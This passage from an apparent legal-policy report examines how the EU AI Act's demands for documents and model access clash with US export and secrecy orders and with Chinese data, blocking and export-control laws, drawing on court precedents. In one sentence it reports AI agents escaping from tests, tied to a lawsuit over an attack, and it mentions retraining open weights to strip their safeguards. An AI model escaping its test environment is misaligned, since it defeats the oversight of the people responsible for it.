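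The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that the order cut off. But ENISA was still due to discuss access with Anthropic on 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. ENISA had therefore probably lost the prospect of access rather than a working account. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version.

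The EU now had to negotiate with the White House as well as Anthropic. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide but said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to foreign partners.

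ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the offer. It is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's testing institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6-Astra, when it received Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

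The US government therefore blocked access for 18 days in June and had some say over foreign partners afterwards. It is unclear how much of the remaining delay the government caused. ENISA and Anthropic spent months arguing over the scope of access, and neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said whether American officials approved the final terms.

None of this put Anthropic under conflicting legal duties, because the EU was asking for access and could not yet compel it. In May, LaCasse writes, the Commission's spokesperson said it would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August. The American order ended a month before those powers began. ENISA's defensive testing is also separate from a compliance evaluation under Article 92.

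### When Washington asks instead of ordering

On the day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. The government had requested this limit but had published no order requiring it. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders and global partners, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

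If the Commission had demanded access to GPT-5.6 under the AI Act, OpenAI could not have said that American law forbade granting it. Neither a request from the White House nor the tariff threats would excuse a refusal, though the Commission might choose to wait for diplomatic reasons if the White House made such a request.

American officials can back their pressure with legal force, though. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company in that position will think hard before giving a foreign government access that American officials oppose.

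Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared crisis. The US government can reply that each extra user adds a risk of leaks. That is a fair reason to insist on secure arrangements, and the Commission plans to have a secure platform for testing advanced models ready by the end of 2026.

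### Classified results and CAISI's terms

An employee with a security clearance who gave the Commission secret results from the White House's classified tests could go to prison, even with an export licence. Only the US government can release such results. It could share them with the EU under an agreement the two signed in 2007 on protecting each other's classified information, but the agreement does not oblige either side to share anything.

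The prohibition could keep some evaluation results out of the model report and the technical documentation. Suppose a classified test finds that the Californian company's model can attack power stations. The company may be unable to tell the AI Office about the test or explain why it delayed the model's release. It could still run its own unclassified test of the same ability and report the results. The Code of Practice accepts such substitutes, so the two laws would conflict only if the Commission insisted on the classified results.

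CAISI's voluntary testing agreements are a lesser obstacle. Their full terms are not public, but breaking a confidentiality clause is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. Many such clauses allow disclosures required by law, although some might allow only those required by American law. The company can avoid most of this problem by asking CAISI for consent or by negotiating an exception for European regulators before testing starts.

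CAISI's findings do not always seem to be secret, since Anthropic has published CAISI's view that Fable's safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the British institute also tested those safeguards before release. Anthropic's later list of commitments to the US government includes early access and quick warnings about misuse, but mentions no duty to keep its own test results from other governments.

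### What protects a trade secret in Brussels

American trade-secret law punishes people who steal secrets, but it leaves a company free to disclose its own. The company can lose legal protection for a secret if it shares it carelessly, however, and the file it hands over may contain secrets that belong to someone else, such as a data supplier. Describing the model's architecture or giving access to its source code would raise these problems more often than submitting an incident report would.

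Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The article also protects "public and national security interests", but does not specify whether these include those of the United States.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The Commission has announced no such arrangement with the United States for AI Act files. The EU and the United States have one for medicines. In 2017 the FDA and its European counterparts agreed to share unredacted factory inspection reports, including trade secrets. Until a similar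 arrangement covers AI, a company that wants both governments to have the same file can send it to each of them.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can also ask for the Commission's documents without giving a reason. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts presume that files in some competition cases are confidential, but they have not yet decided whether the same presumption covers AI Act files. The company should therefore mark its secrets clearly and explain what harm their release would do.

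### Could American opponents use what the company tells Brussels?

Incident reports carry the greatest risk in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The FTC has demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI had told the AI Office that its engineers knew by June that agents could escape from tests, California's lawyers would want to use that statement as evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

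People suing OpenAI in America might not need the Commission's help to get its report. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and OpenAI would have kept a copy. Article 78 binds European officials, so it would not stop an American judge from ordering OpenAI to produce that copy. In competition cases, American courts have differed on whether companies must hand over their communications with the Commission. A court in Washington ordered disclosure in a dispute over vitamins in 2002. A federal court in California refused to order a chemicals company to disclose its communications in 2007, after the Commission objected.

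A company can lower the risk by reporting facts and leaving out its lawyers' opinions. If it gives the Commission a confidential legal memo, most American courts will hold that it can no longer keep the memo from other opponents. It can also ask the judge to restrict who may see the European file. EU law offers some help, because in competition cases the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same limit probably applies under the AI Act.

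The company cannot remove the risk altogether, but the European report adds less to it than it might seem, because California can already demand the engineers' messages and test logs on which the report was based. The greater danger is inconsistency, since a developer that describes an escape as predictable in the EU and unforeseeable in California will struggle to defend both accounts.

### What would create a true conflict

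By early December 2026, no developer had publicly told the Commission that American law forbade it to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission's questions are confidential, so one of them may have raised the point privately. The June order came closest to forbidding compliance, but it ended 33 days before the Commission could compel access.

A repeat of that order could produce the first clear case. Suppose that in March 2027 the Californian company's model is on sale in France when Commerce bars all foreigners from using it. The Commission then demands access through an API under Article 92, to investigate something the model did while Europeans were using it. The company applies for a licence and Commerce refuses. The company would then commit an offence in the United States by giving European officials access, and the Commission could fine it if it didn't.

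Even then, the Commission would have ways to avoid the clash. It could extend its deadline, or ask for existing test records that the order didn't cover. It could also appoint American experts in the United States to carry out the evaluation. They could use the model without breaking a ban on foreign users, and they could send their findings to Brussels unless Commerce had restricted those as well.

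## Chinese developers and China's controls on data and technology leaving the country

A company in China needs permission before it gives a foreign enforcement body any data stored in the country, even if the data isn't secret. American law, by contrast, lets a developer answer the European Commission unless a particular rule or order forbids it. In 2026 the Chinese government also forbade anyone to cooperate with a Commission investigation of a Chinese company, although that case concerned subsidies rather than AI.

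These rules affect developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Moonshot (maker of Kimi). Chinese chatbots receive a tiny share of European chatbot traffic, but that figure excludes Europeans who download Chinese models and run them on their own servers.

### Permission before data leaves China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" (Cyber Policy Portal translation) without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, which includes an engineer's test log. A breach can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about €600,000, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). As Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out, the law does not identify which authority must give the approval,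 so a developer with two weeks to answer the AI Office might spend part of that time finding out which authority to ask.

Other provisions cover particular kinds of data:

- Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same approval rule to personal information, such as users' names and conversations. Fines for serious breaches of this law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.
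- Article 31 of the Data Security Law sets extra conditions for exporting "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector.
- Article 28 of the State Secrets Law forbids sending material that contains state secrets abroad without approval, and a breach can be a crime. A developer that tests its model with a government laboratory might hold such material.

A company can avoid Article 41 by removing users' names from an incident report, but the rest of the report would still be data under Article 36.

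Article 36 applies only to data stored in China, so it does not cover logs that a Chinese developer keeps in a Frankfurt data centre while serving Europeans from there. The AI Act may also ease the conflict, because it requires the developer's authorised representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation. If the representative is a private firm in Dublin and the developer sends it the file before release, the developer is not giving the file to an enforcement body, and a copy is already outside China when the AI Office asks for it. Chinese officials could still call this a way around the law, since the representative holds the file mainly so that European officials can see it.

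### Does the AI Office count as an enforcement body?

Neither law defines "law enforcement". The Chinese term, *zhifa*, covers not only the police, as the English suggests, but also agencies that inspect and fine businesses. The AI Office resembles such an agency when it sends a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act, because the Commission can fine a company that does not answer.

The AI Act also requires routine paperwork, such as the notice that a model will cross the computing threshold. This is more like a Chinese carmaker sending crash-test results to a European approval authority. Exporters in many industries send technical files to foreign regulators, and trade would slow greatly if Beijing had to approve each one. It would make sense to exempt routine filings and apply Article 36 to demands made during an investigation. The August 2026 requests are hard to classify because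 they were a general round of questions, but refusing to answer could lead to a fine.

No Chinese authority appears to have said publicly how Article 36 applies to the AI Office. Until one does, a cautious company would ask for approval before answering any formal request.

China may grant approval, as it did in a dispute over company audits. American inspectors spent more than a decade trying to examine the work of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the inspectors did not get access. Regulators from the two countries signed an agreement in August 2022, and inspectors examined files in Hong Kong that autumn. China had a strong reason to agree, because its companies could have lost access to American investors. The EU has less to bargain with as long as Chinese developers earn little from AI in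 Europe.

### The blocking rules and the Nuctech case

China also has blocking laws, which forbid compliance with particular foreign measures. The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules, adopted in January 2021, deal mainly with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, as American sanctions often do. The ministry issued its first order under them in May 2026, forbidding anyone in China to apply American sanctions against five Chinese refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A request from the AI Office does not restrict trade with a third country, so these rules fit it poorly.

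The State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation in April 2026 that fits better. It covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that several key terms remain undefined. The South China Morning Post reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

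The Justice Ministry first used the regulation on 15 May 2026, against the European Commission. Two years earlier, Commission officials had inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to find out whether it had received unfair subsidies. They asked for employees' emails, which were on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision and the requests, arguing that obeying would break the data, privacy and secrecy laws described above. The court's president refused in August 2024. One reason, according to the court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), was that the companies had not shown that they had sought Chinese authorisation. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* reports that the main case was still pending in June 2026.

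The ministry's notice went further than the approval rule in Article 36. It forbade any organisation or individual to carry out the Commission's measures or help carry them out, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. A company can apply for an exemption. Without one, anyone who cooperates risks penalties and damages claims in China, as Mei (2026) explains in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*. On 19 August the ministry reached a similar finding about the Commission's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

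Both findings concern the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation. In the Nuctech case, the ministry objected that the Commission wanted broad and unnecessary information. That objection would be harder to make to a request for one safety test of a model on sale in France. But the ministry itself decides whether a request is broad and unnecessary, and it can act long after an investigation begins.

A similar order against an AI Act request would create a conflict, because the Commission could fine the developer for withholding what the Chinese government had forbidden it to hand over. If the developer stopped complying, the AI Act would also require its representative in Europe to end the mandate and tell the AI Office why, while the Chinese order would forbid the representative to assist the Office. A small Irish firm acting as representative could probably ignore the order if it had no business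 in China, but a global law firm with an office in Shanghai could not safely do so.

### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

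Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that China's draft export rules would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for settings such as national defence. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. Exporters could need a licence for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the values set during training) or certain world-leading abilities. Chan names Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

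China's threshold is based on a model's size, whereas the EU's is based on the number of operations used to train it. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each word fragment. By the usual estimate, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time and trains on 20 trillion word fragments needs 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24, training operations. That is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but China could restrict the model's export.

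The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that licences would be almost automatic for new open-source releases and for exports to data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. The draft also excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By contrast, the American order of June 2026 barred foreigners from using two models even remotely.

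One duty already applies. Since 16 October, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and this will continue until the final list takes effect. They must register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license it for use abroad
- come under foreign ownership or control while they own it
- meet any other condition that the ministry announces.

The exporter gives the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

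### What a Chinese developer could send to Brussels

A technical file for the AI Office meets none of the three specific conditions for registration. The Office would learn how the model works but would get no right to use the technology. The file might not count as an export under the final list, because China's general regulation on technology trade covers transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The ministry could still decide that handing over a detailed description of a secret training method transfers technology, whoever receives it.

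The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different requests if the AI Office counts as an enforcement body and the material is stored in China.

| What the AI Office might want | Data and secrecy laws | Export controls, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report with date, harm and cause | Approval needed | Little or nothing to control |
| Results of safety tests | Approval needed; stricter rules if they contain state secrets | Possible problem if they explain a controlled hacking method |
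| Architecture and training method | Approval needed for unpublished records | Licence possible for the largest models, unless already public |
| Source code | Approval needed | Licence or ban possible, unless already public |
| Access through an API | Probably no approval, since the model generates new answers | Not covered |
| Published weights | No approval, since the Office can download them | Not covered |

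For developers that publish their work, China's data laws are a bigger obstacle than its licensing rules for technology exports. DeepSeek has described the architecture and training of several models in public papers, and a licence rule would not cover what those papers contain. It has published much less about its training data and internal incidents, which a European investigator would probably ask about.

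A developer that needed an export licence could also miss the Commission's deadline, because the general regulation gives Chinese officials up to 30 working days to decide on the first application. As with an American export order, the Commission could extend its deadline or, if the Chinese government agreed, use experts in China.

An export ban would be harder to reconcile with an EU request than a licensing requirement, because a company cannot get a licence for a banned export. But the EU is unlikely to ask for most of the banned technology. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a model trained on sensitive Chinese government data is unlikely to be sold in the EU.

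### The Chinese government's case

The Commerce Ministry presents the October proposal as routine. Its spokesperson told CCTV News that China has revised its list several times since 2001, that every major economy controls sensitive technology, and that the changes are aimed at no particular country. The ministry says terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids, weapons makers or government networks, and that controls keep such technology out of their hands and keep AI under human control. It adds that easy licences for open-source work let other countries share the benefits, and that China supports developing countries in building their own AI.

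China's Justice Ministry argues that the EU wrote the Foreign Subsidies Regulation alone and cannot use it to demand whatever data it likes from inside China. It accuses the Commission of singling out Chinese companies and using fair competition as a cover for protectionism. It says China "will never accept" what it calls long-arm jurisdiction (translation by Geopolitechs). The Commerce Ministry said it would rather settle the dispute through dialogue. Chinese commentators add that a foreign authority should ask the Chinese government for help instead of threatening a company with fines.

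Europeans cannot easily dismiss this view, because the EU has a similar rule. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, unless the regulation allows the transfer on other grounds. But China's position is harder to accept because China also applies its own laws abroad. Its Data Security Law covers data handling abroad that harms China's national security, and its privacy law covers foreign companies that sell to people in China.

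The discrimination complaint is also weaker for the AI Act than for subsidies, because the Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate American companies first.

Incident reporting between governments could meet both sides' concerns. Chan reports that China and the United States have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. If China agreed to a similar system with the EU, the AI Office could learn of a serious incident without asking a Chinese company to break Chinese law, though it would receive only what the Chinese government chose to share.

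### Chinese developers and the AI Office so far

The list of Code of Practice signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had still not signed by early 2026, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

One reason for not signing may be that signatories promise to report some incidents within two days, but a Chinese company might first need approval in China, which has no published timetable. The companies may also see little benefit in signing while they sell so little in Europe.

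Neither the Commission nor the main Chinese developers seem to have said whether those developers have appointed representatives under the AI Act or received the August 2026 requests. Virkkunen said requests had gone to providers around the world, which suggests that some Chinese developers received them, but she named no Chinese company. Chinese businesses almost certainly know about the rules, since Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, described the AI Office's new powers to Yicai's readers in August.

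Chinese developers have resisted some European regulators and cooperated with others. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. A year later Italy's competition authority closed a case against DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers. Alibaba has more experience with the European Commission, to which its online marketplace AliExpress made binding commitments under the Digital Services Act in June 2025.

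A company with customers, staff and money in Europe, such as Alibaba, has good reason to cooperate. A smaller developer that only publishes its weights could ignore a European fine more easily, because the EU would struggle to collect it in China.

### Published weights are easy to test and hard to withdraw

The Next Web reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, has open weights, so anyone can download it. The AI Office, or a laboratory working for it, could run the model on its own computers without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on one or two servers with the largest AI chips.

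In one respect, officials can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can retrain it to remove its safeguards, as a criminal might, and measure what it can do afterwards. If they had access only through an API, they would have to trust the developer to provide a version without safeguards.

Officials can't learn from the weights alone what data the developer used, which risks it considered or whether the model escaped during an internal test. The AI Office would still need documents to answer those questions, and the developer might need Chinese approval to send them. This problem arises much less often with open models below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, because the Act exempts them from the documentation duty.

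If tests showed the model was dangerous, the Commission could use Article 93 to make Moonshot stop offering it in Europe. Moonshot could close its API to Europeans and remove the weights from its own pages, and the Commission could ask sites such as Hugging Face to delete their copies. None of this would affect a copy already on a company's server in Milan. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores in 2025, but people there could still download DeepSeek's models.

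Correcting a fault is hard for the same reason. The developer of a closed model can fix it on its own servers, and every customer then uses the new version. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but it can't make anyone install it. It also doesn't see what people do with their own copies, so it may never learn of an incident it ought to report.

The EU can act against European companies that use the model, such as a bank that builds a chatbot on it. A developer can shift more responsibility to these companies by excluding the EU in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe counts as the model's provider. The bank would have to give the AI Office documents about training that took place in China, which it would need to get from the Chinese developer.

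## How courts and regulators decide when two countries' laws clash

When two governments give a company opposite orders, it has to explain to a regulator, and perhaps later to a judge, why it disobeyed one of them. No EU court has yet ruled on such a clash under the AI Act. But American and European courts have decided comparable disputes about a plane crash, insurance, vitamins and phone lines, and their rulings suggest which defences a developer could use.

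Judges call their restraint towards other countries' laws comity. An American judge may apply it when deciding whether to hear a lawsuit about conduct abroad, whether to order a company to produce documents from abroad, or how severely to punish a company that fails to produce them. The judge considers how much each country has at stake and whether the company could obey both countries' laws.

In Europe, the Commission usually has to deal with the clash first, because it decides what to request, when the answer is due and how large a fine to impose. A 1991 agreement commits the Commission and the American competition authorities to consider each other's important interests in competition cases, but it does not cover the AI Act.

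### A plane crash and a French blocking law

On 19 August 1980 a small French plane crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger. The victims sued the makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for design documents kept in France. The companies replied that a French blocking law made it a crime to hand over the documents unless American courts requested them from the French authorities under a treaty.

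The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the dispute in 1987, in a case known as *Aérospatiale*. All nine justices agreed that the treaty was not the only lawful way to get evidence from France, and five of them refused to make American courts try it first. The majority held that a foreign blocking law does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure, even if the company would break that law by obeying. Judges should still consider the other country's interests in each case. The Court pointed to five questions from a draft by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes guides to American law:

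- How important is the information to the case?
- How specific is the request?
- Did the information originate in the United States?
- Is there another way to get it?
- Would withholding it harm important American interests, and would disclosing it harm those of the other country?

The majority reasoned that the French companies had chosen to sell planes in the United States, so they should face the same demands as their American competitors. But the Court also told judges to protect foreign companies from excessive requests. It contrasted asking who flew the test flights with asking for every engineering drawing of one part of the wing.

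Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the other four justices, wanted courts to try the treaty first in most cases. He thought judges were poorly equipped to balance their own country's interests against another's, and that governments had already done so when they negotiated the treaty. His worry seems justified. According to Geopolitechs, American courts have since overwhelmingly put their own need for evidence first.

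A blocking law can still reduce the punishment for not complying with a court order. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), Swiss law barred a Swiss company from producing bank records. The US Supreme Court held that the trial judge could order the company to produce them but should not have dismissed its lawsuit when it didn't, because the company had tried in good faith to comply.

### When a company can obey both laws

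In *Hartford Fire* (1993), 19 American states and private plaintiffs accused insurers of agreeing to restrict the liability cover that businesses could buy. Some of the accused were London reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They argued that American courts should decline to hear the claims against them because their conduct was lawful under Britain's insurance regulations.

Five of the nine justices disagreed. Justice David Souter's majority opinion allowed courts to dismiss such a case on comity grounds only if foreign law required what American law prohibited, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. British law had not required the agreement, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia warned of "sharp and unnecessary conflict with the legitimate interests of other countries", quoted in the law review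 note *Hartford Fire Ins. v. California*.

Few complaints about the AI Act would meet Souter's test for a true conflict. For example, American law may let a developer release a model without a detailed risk report, but it does not forbid writing one.

### When a government says it gave the order

In the vitamin C litigation, a court had to decide how to respond when a foreign government confirmed companies' claims that its law required their conduct. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices and limiting exports. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to coordinate. The trial judge was not persuaded, partly because China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped managing vitamin C exports in 2002. A jury found against the manufacturers in 2013, and the judgment came to about $147 million.

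The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned that judgment in 2016. It held that American courts had to accept any reasonable account a foreign government gave them of its own law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule in 2018. It held that judges should treat such an account with respect but also examine how clear and well supported it is, why the government gave it, how transparent the country's legal system is, and whether the government has said something different elsewhere.

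The Second Circuit then interpreted the Chinese rules itself. In 2021 it decided by two votes to one that they had required the manufacturers to fix prices, so the manufacturers could not have obeyed both countries' laws. After weighing the interests on each side, the court ordered the case dismissed, ending 16 years of litigation. A letter from a ministry can therefore help a company a great deal, as long as the ministry's other statements and the text of the law support it.

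### How far Europe accepts compulsion as a defence

European courts also distinguish between what foreign law allows and what it requires. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), foreign producers challenged the Commission's fines for coordinating the prices they charged in Europe. The American producers pointed to a US law that exempts export cartels from American competition law. The Court of Justice answered that this law permitted export cartels but did not require them, so it did not conflict with European law.

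If a law does require the conduct, a company may have a defence. The Court held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that EU competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative, so they do not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. But that case concerned French law, and the Commission has been slower to excuse companies because of laws outside the EU.

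In 2010, for example, it fined 11 airlines about €799 million for coordinating surcharges on air cargo. Several argued that foreign governments had required them to coordinate. The Commission did not accept this as a full defence, but it reduced every fine by 15% because regulation had arguably encouraged airlines to coordinate. (The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2015 over contradictions in its reasoning, and the Commission issued a corrected one in 2017.)

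These cases were about how companies behaved in a market. The Commission has been stricter when companies withhold information. Geopolitechs describes an investigation around 2010 into subsidised paper, in which Chinese banks cited confidentiality rules and did not hand over all their loan records. The Commission replaced the Chinese figures with much higher interest rates from elsewhere and concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies. The paper makers challenged the decision in the EU courts and lost.

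The closest precedent for the AI Act is the dispute over Nuctech's emails in China. In August 2024 the president of the EU General Court wrote that companies choosing to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, rely on another state's rules to resist EU law. Otherwise a company could obstruct an investigation by storing its data abroad, and foreign-controlled companies would have an advantage over European ones. In *Aérospatiale*, the US Supreme Court had already made nearly the same point about competition.

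The president did not rule out that a court might, in exceptional cases, weigh the risks a company faces under foreign law. But Nuctech had not shown that the emails contained state secrets, suggested another way to provide the information, or explained why its staff in Europe could not open the emails on their own laptops. According to Simmons & Simmons, the vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in March 2025. The vice-president treated possible Chinese fines as financial harm, which money can usually repair, and found the risk of heavier penalties unproven or too uncertain.

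Both rulings were about whether to suspend the Commission's demands during the main case, so they do not settle it. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said that EU officials had made it hand over information "under duress", according to MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*. China issued its order forbidding cooperation a month later. Simmons & Simmons expect the final judgment to affect the Commission's powers under other laws, possibly including AI law.

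### The EU's own barriers to foreign demands

The EU also restricts what companies may give foreign authorities. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally makes foreign orders for personal data unenforceable without an international agreement. The regulation's exceptions include transfers that serve an important public interest recognised by EU law.

The Commission explained this rule to the US Supreme Court in 2017, after American prosecutors demanded emails Microsoft stored in Dublin. It wrote that an American warrant does not by itself make a transfer lawful under European law, but that one of the regulation's exceptions might. Congress changed the American law in March 2018, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. So under Article 48, a company has to look for a lawful way to comply with a foreign demand before refusing it. The Commission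 could reasonably expect an American or Chinese developer to do the same.

The EU's stricter blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists, none of which concerns AI. The EU adopted it in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. A company can ask the Commission for an exemption if obeying the ban would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU.

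The Court of Justice interpreted the EU blocking statute in *Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20) in December 2021. A subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch shortly after American sanctions returned in 2018. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States. The Court held that the ban on complying with the sanctions applied even though no American official had ordered the subsidiary to cancel. If the evidence suggested that the subsidiary had acted because of the sanctions, it had to prove another reason.

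But the Court also told the German judges to consider whether reviving the contracts would cost the company too much, given the penalties it might face in the United States, and to take into account that it had not asked the Commission for an exemption. European judges are willing to weigh a foreign penalty, at least when the EU's own law has put a company in a difficult position. A developer could argue that they should do the same under the AI Act, but it would have to explain why the reasoning should apply when a foreign government created the difficulty.

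### What the AI Act's rules leave out

The AI Act has no procedure for a provider whose home government forbids it to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the Act's procedural rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that could lead to a fine. It does not mention foreign legal obstacles either.

Some of these rules make a clash more likely. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. A ban by the provider's own government could count as such a constraint, and the rules make no exception for it. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. If an American export licence required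 the provider to record foreign use of its model, the provider could not comply with both requirements.

Other rules may help avoid a clash. In setting a deadline, the Commission must consider the relevant facts, the law and the interests at stake, so it could take a foreign ban into account. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons, but must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider could use this response to present the foreign law, its request for permission and the refusal.

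### An American developer cites a secrecy order

Suppose that in 2027 the AI Office asks the Californian company for the report on every test of whether its model can attack power stations. The company sends 40 reports and withholds two, which cover tests that a federal agency ran. The agency classified the results and told the company in writing not to disclose them. The company asks the agency to release a summary, and the agency refuses.

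Judging by the Nuctech order, the Commission would probably ask:

- Which rule forbids the disclosure, and does it cover everything that the company has withheld?
- Did the company ask for permission, and did its government refuse?
- Can the company provide the information in another way?
- Can its staff in Europe already open the files?

The company has good answers. It has withheld only what the order covers, it has a written refusal, and none of its European staff has seen the reports. It could also offer to repeat the tests with unclassified methods while AI Office staff watch. The Commission would probably accept, because it would learn roughly what it wanted to know and the Code of Practice already allows substitutes for classified tests.

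If the Commission fined the company anyway, the company would struggle to argue that it had not acted intentionally, because it knew it was withholding the reports. It could argue more convincingly that it had no free choice, as in *Ladbroke Racing*, and that the Commission did not need the two reports once it had an equivalent test. Challenging the fine would be somewhat risky, because the Court can increase or reduce it.

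The defence would be much weaker if the company had withheld all 42 reports, or had not mentioned the secrecy order until after the deadline. It would also be weaker if the company had asked the agency to classify the results to keep them from the Commission. European judges could have trouble checking this because they could not read the reports either. They would have to rely on the agency's letter and on how American officials had treated similar tests.

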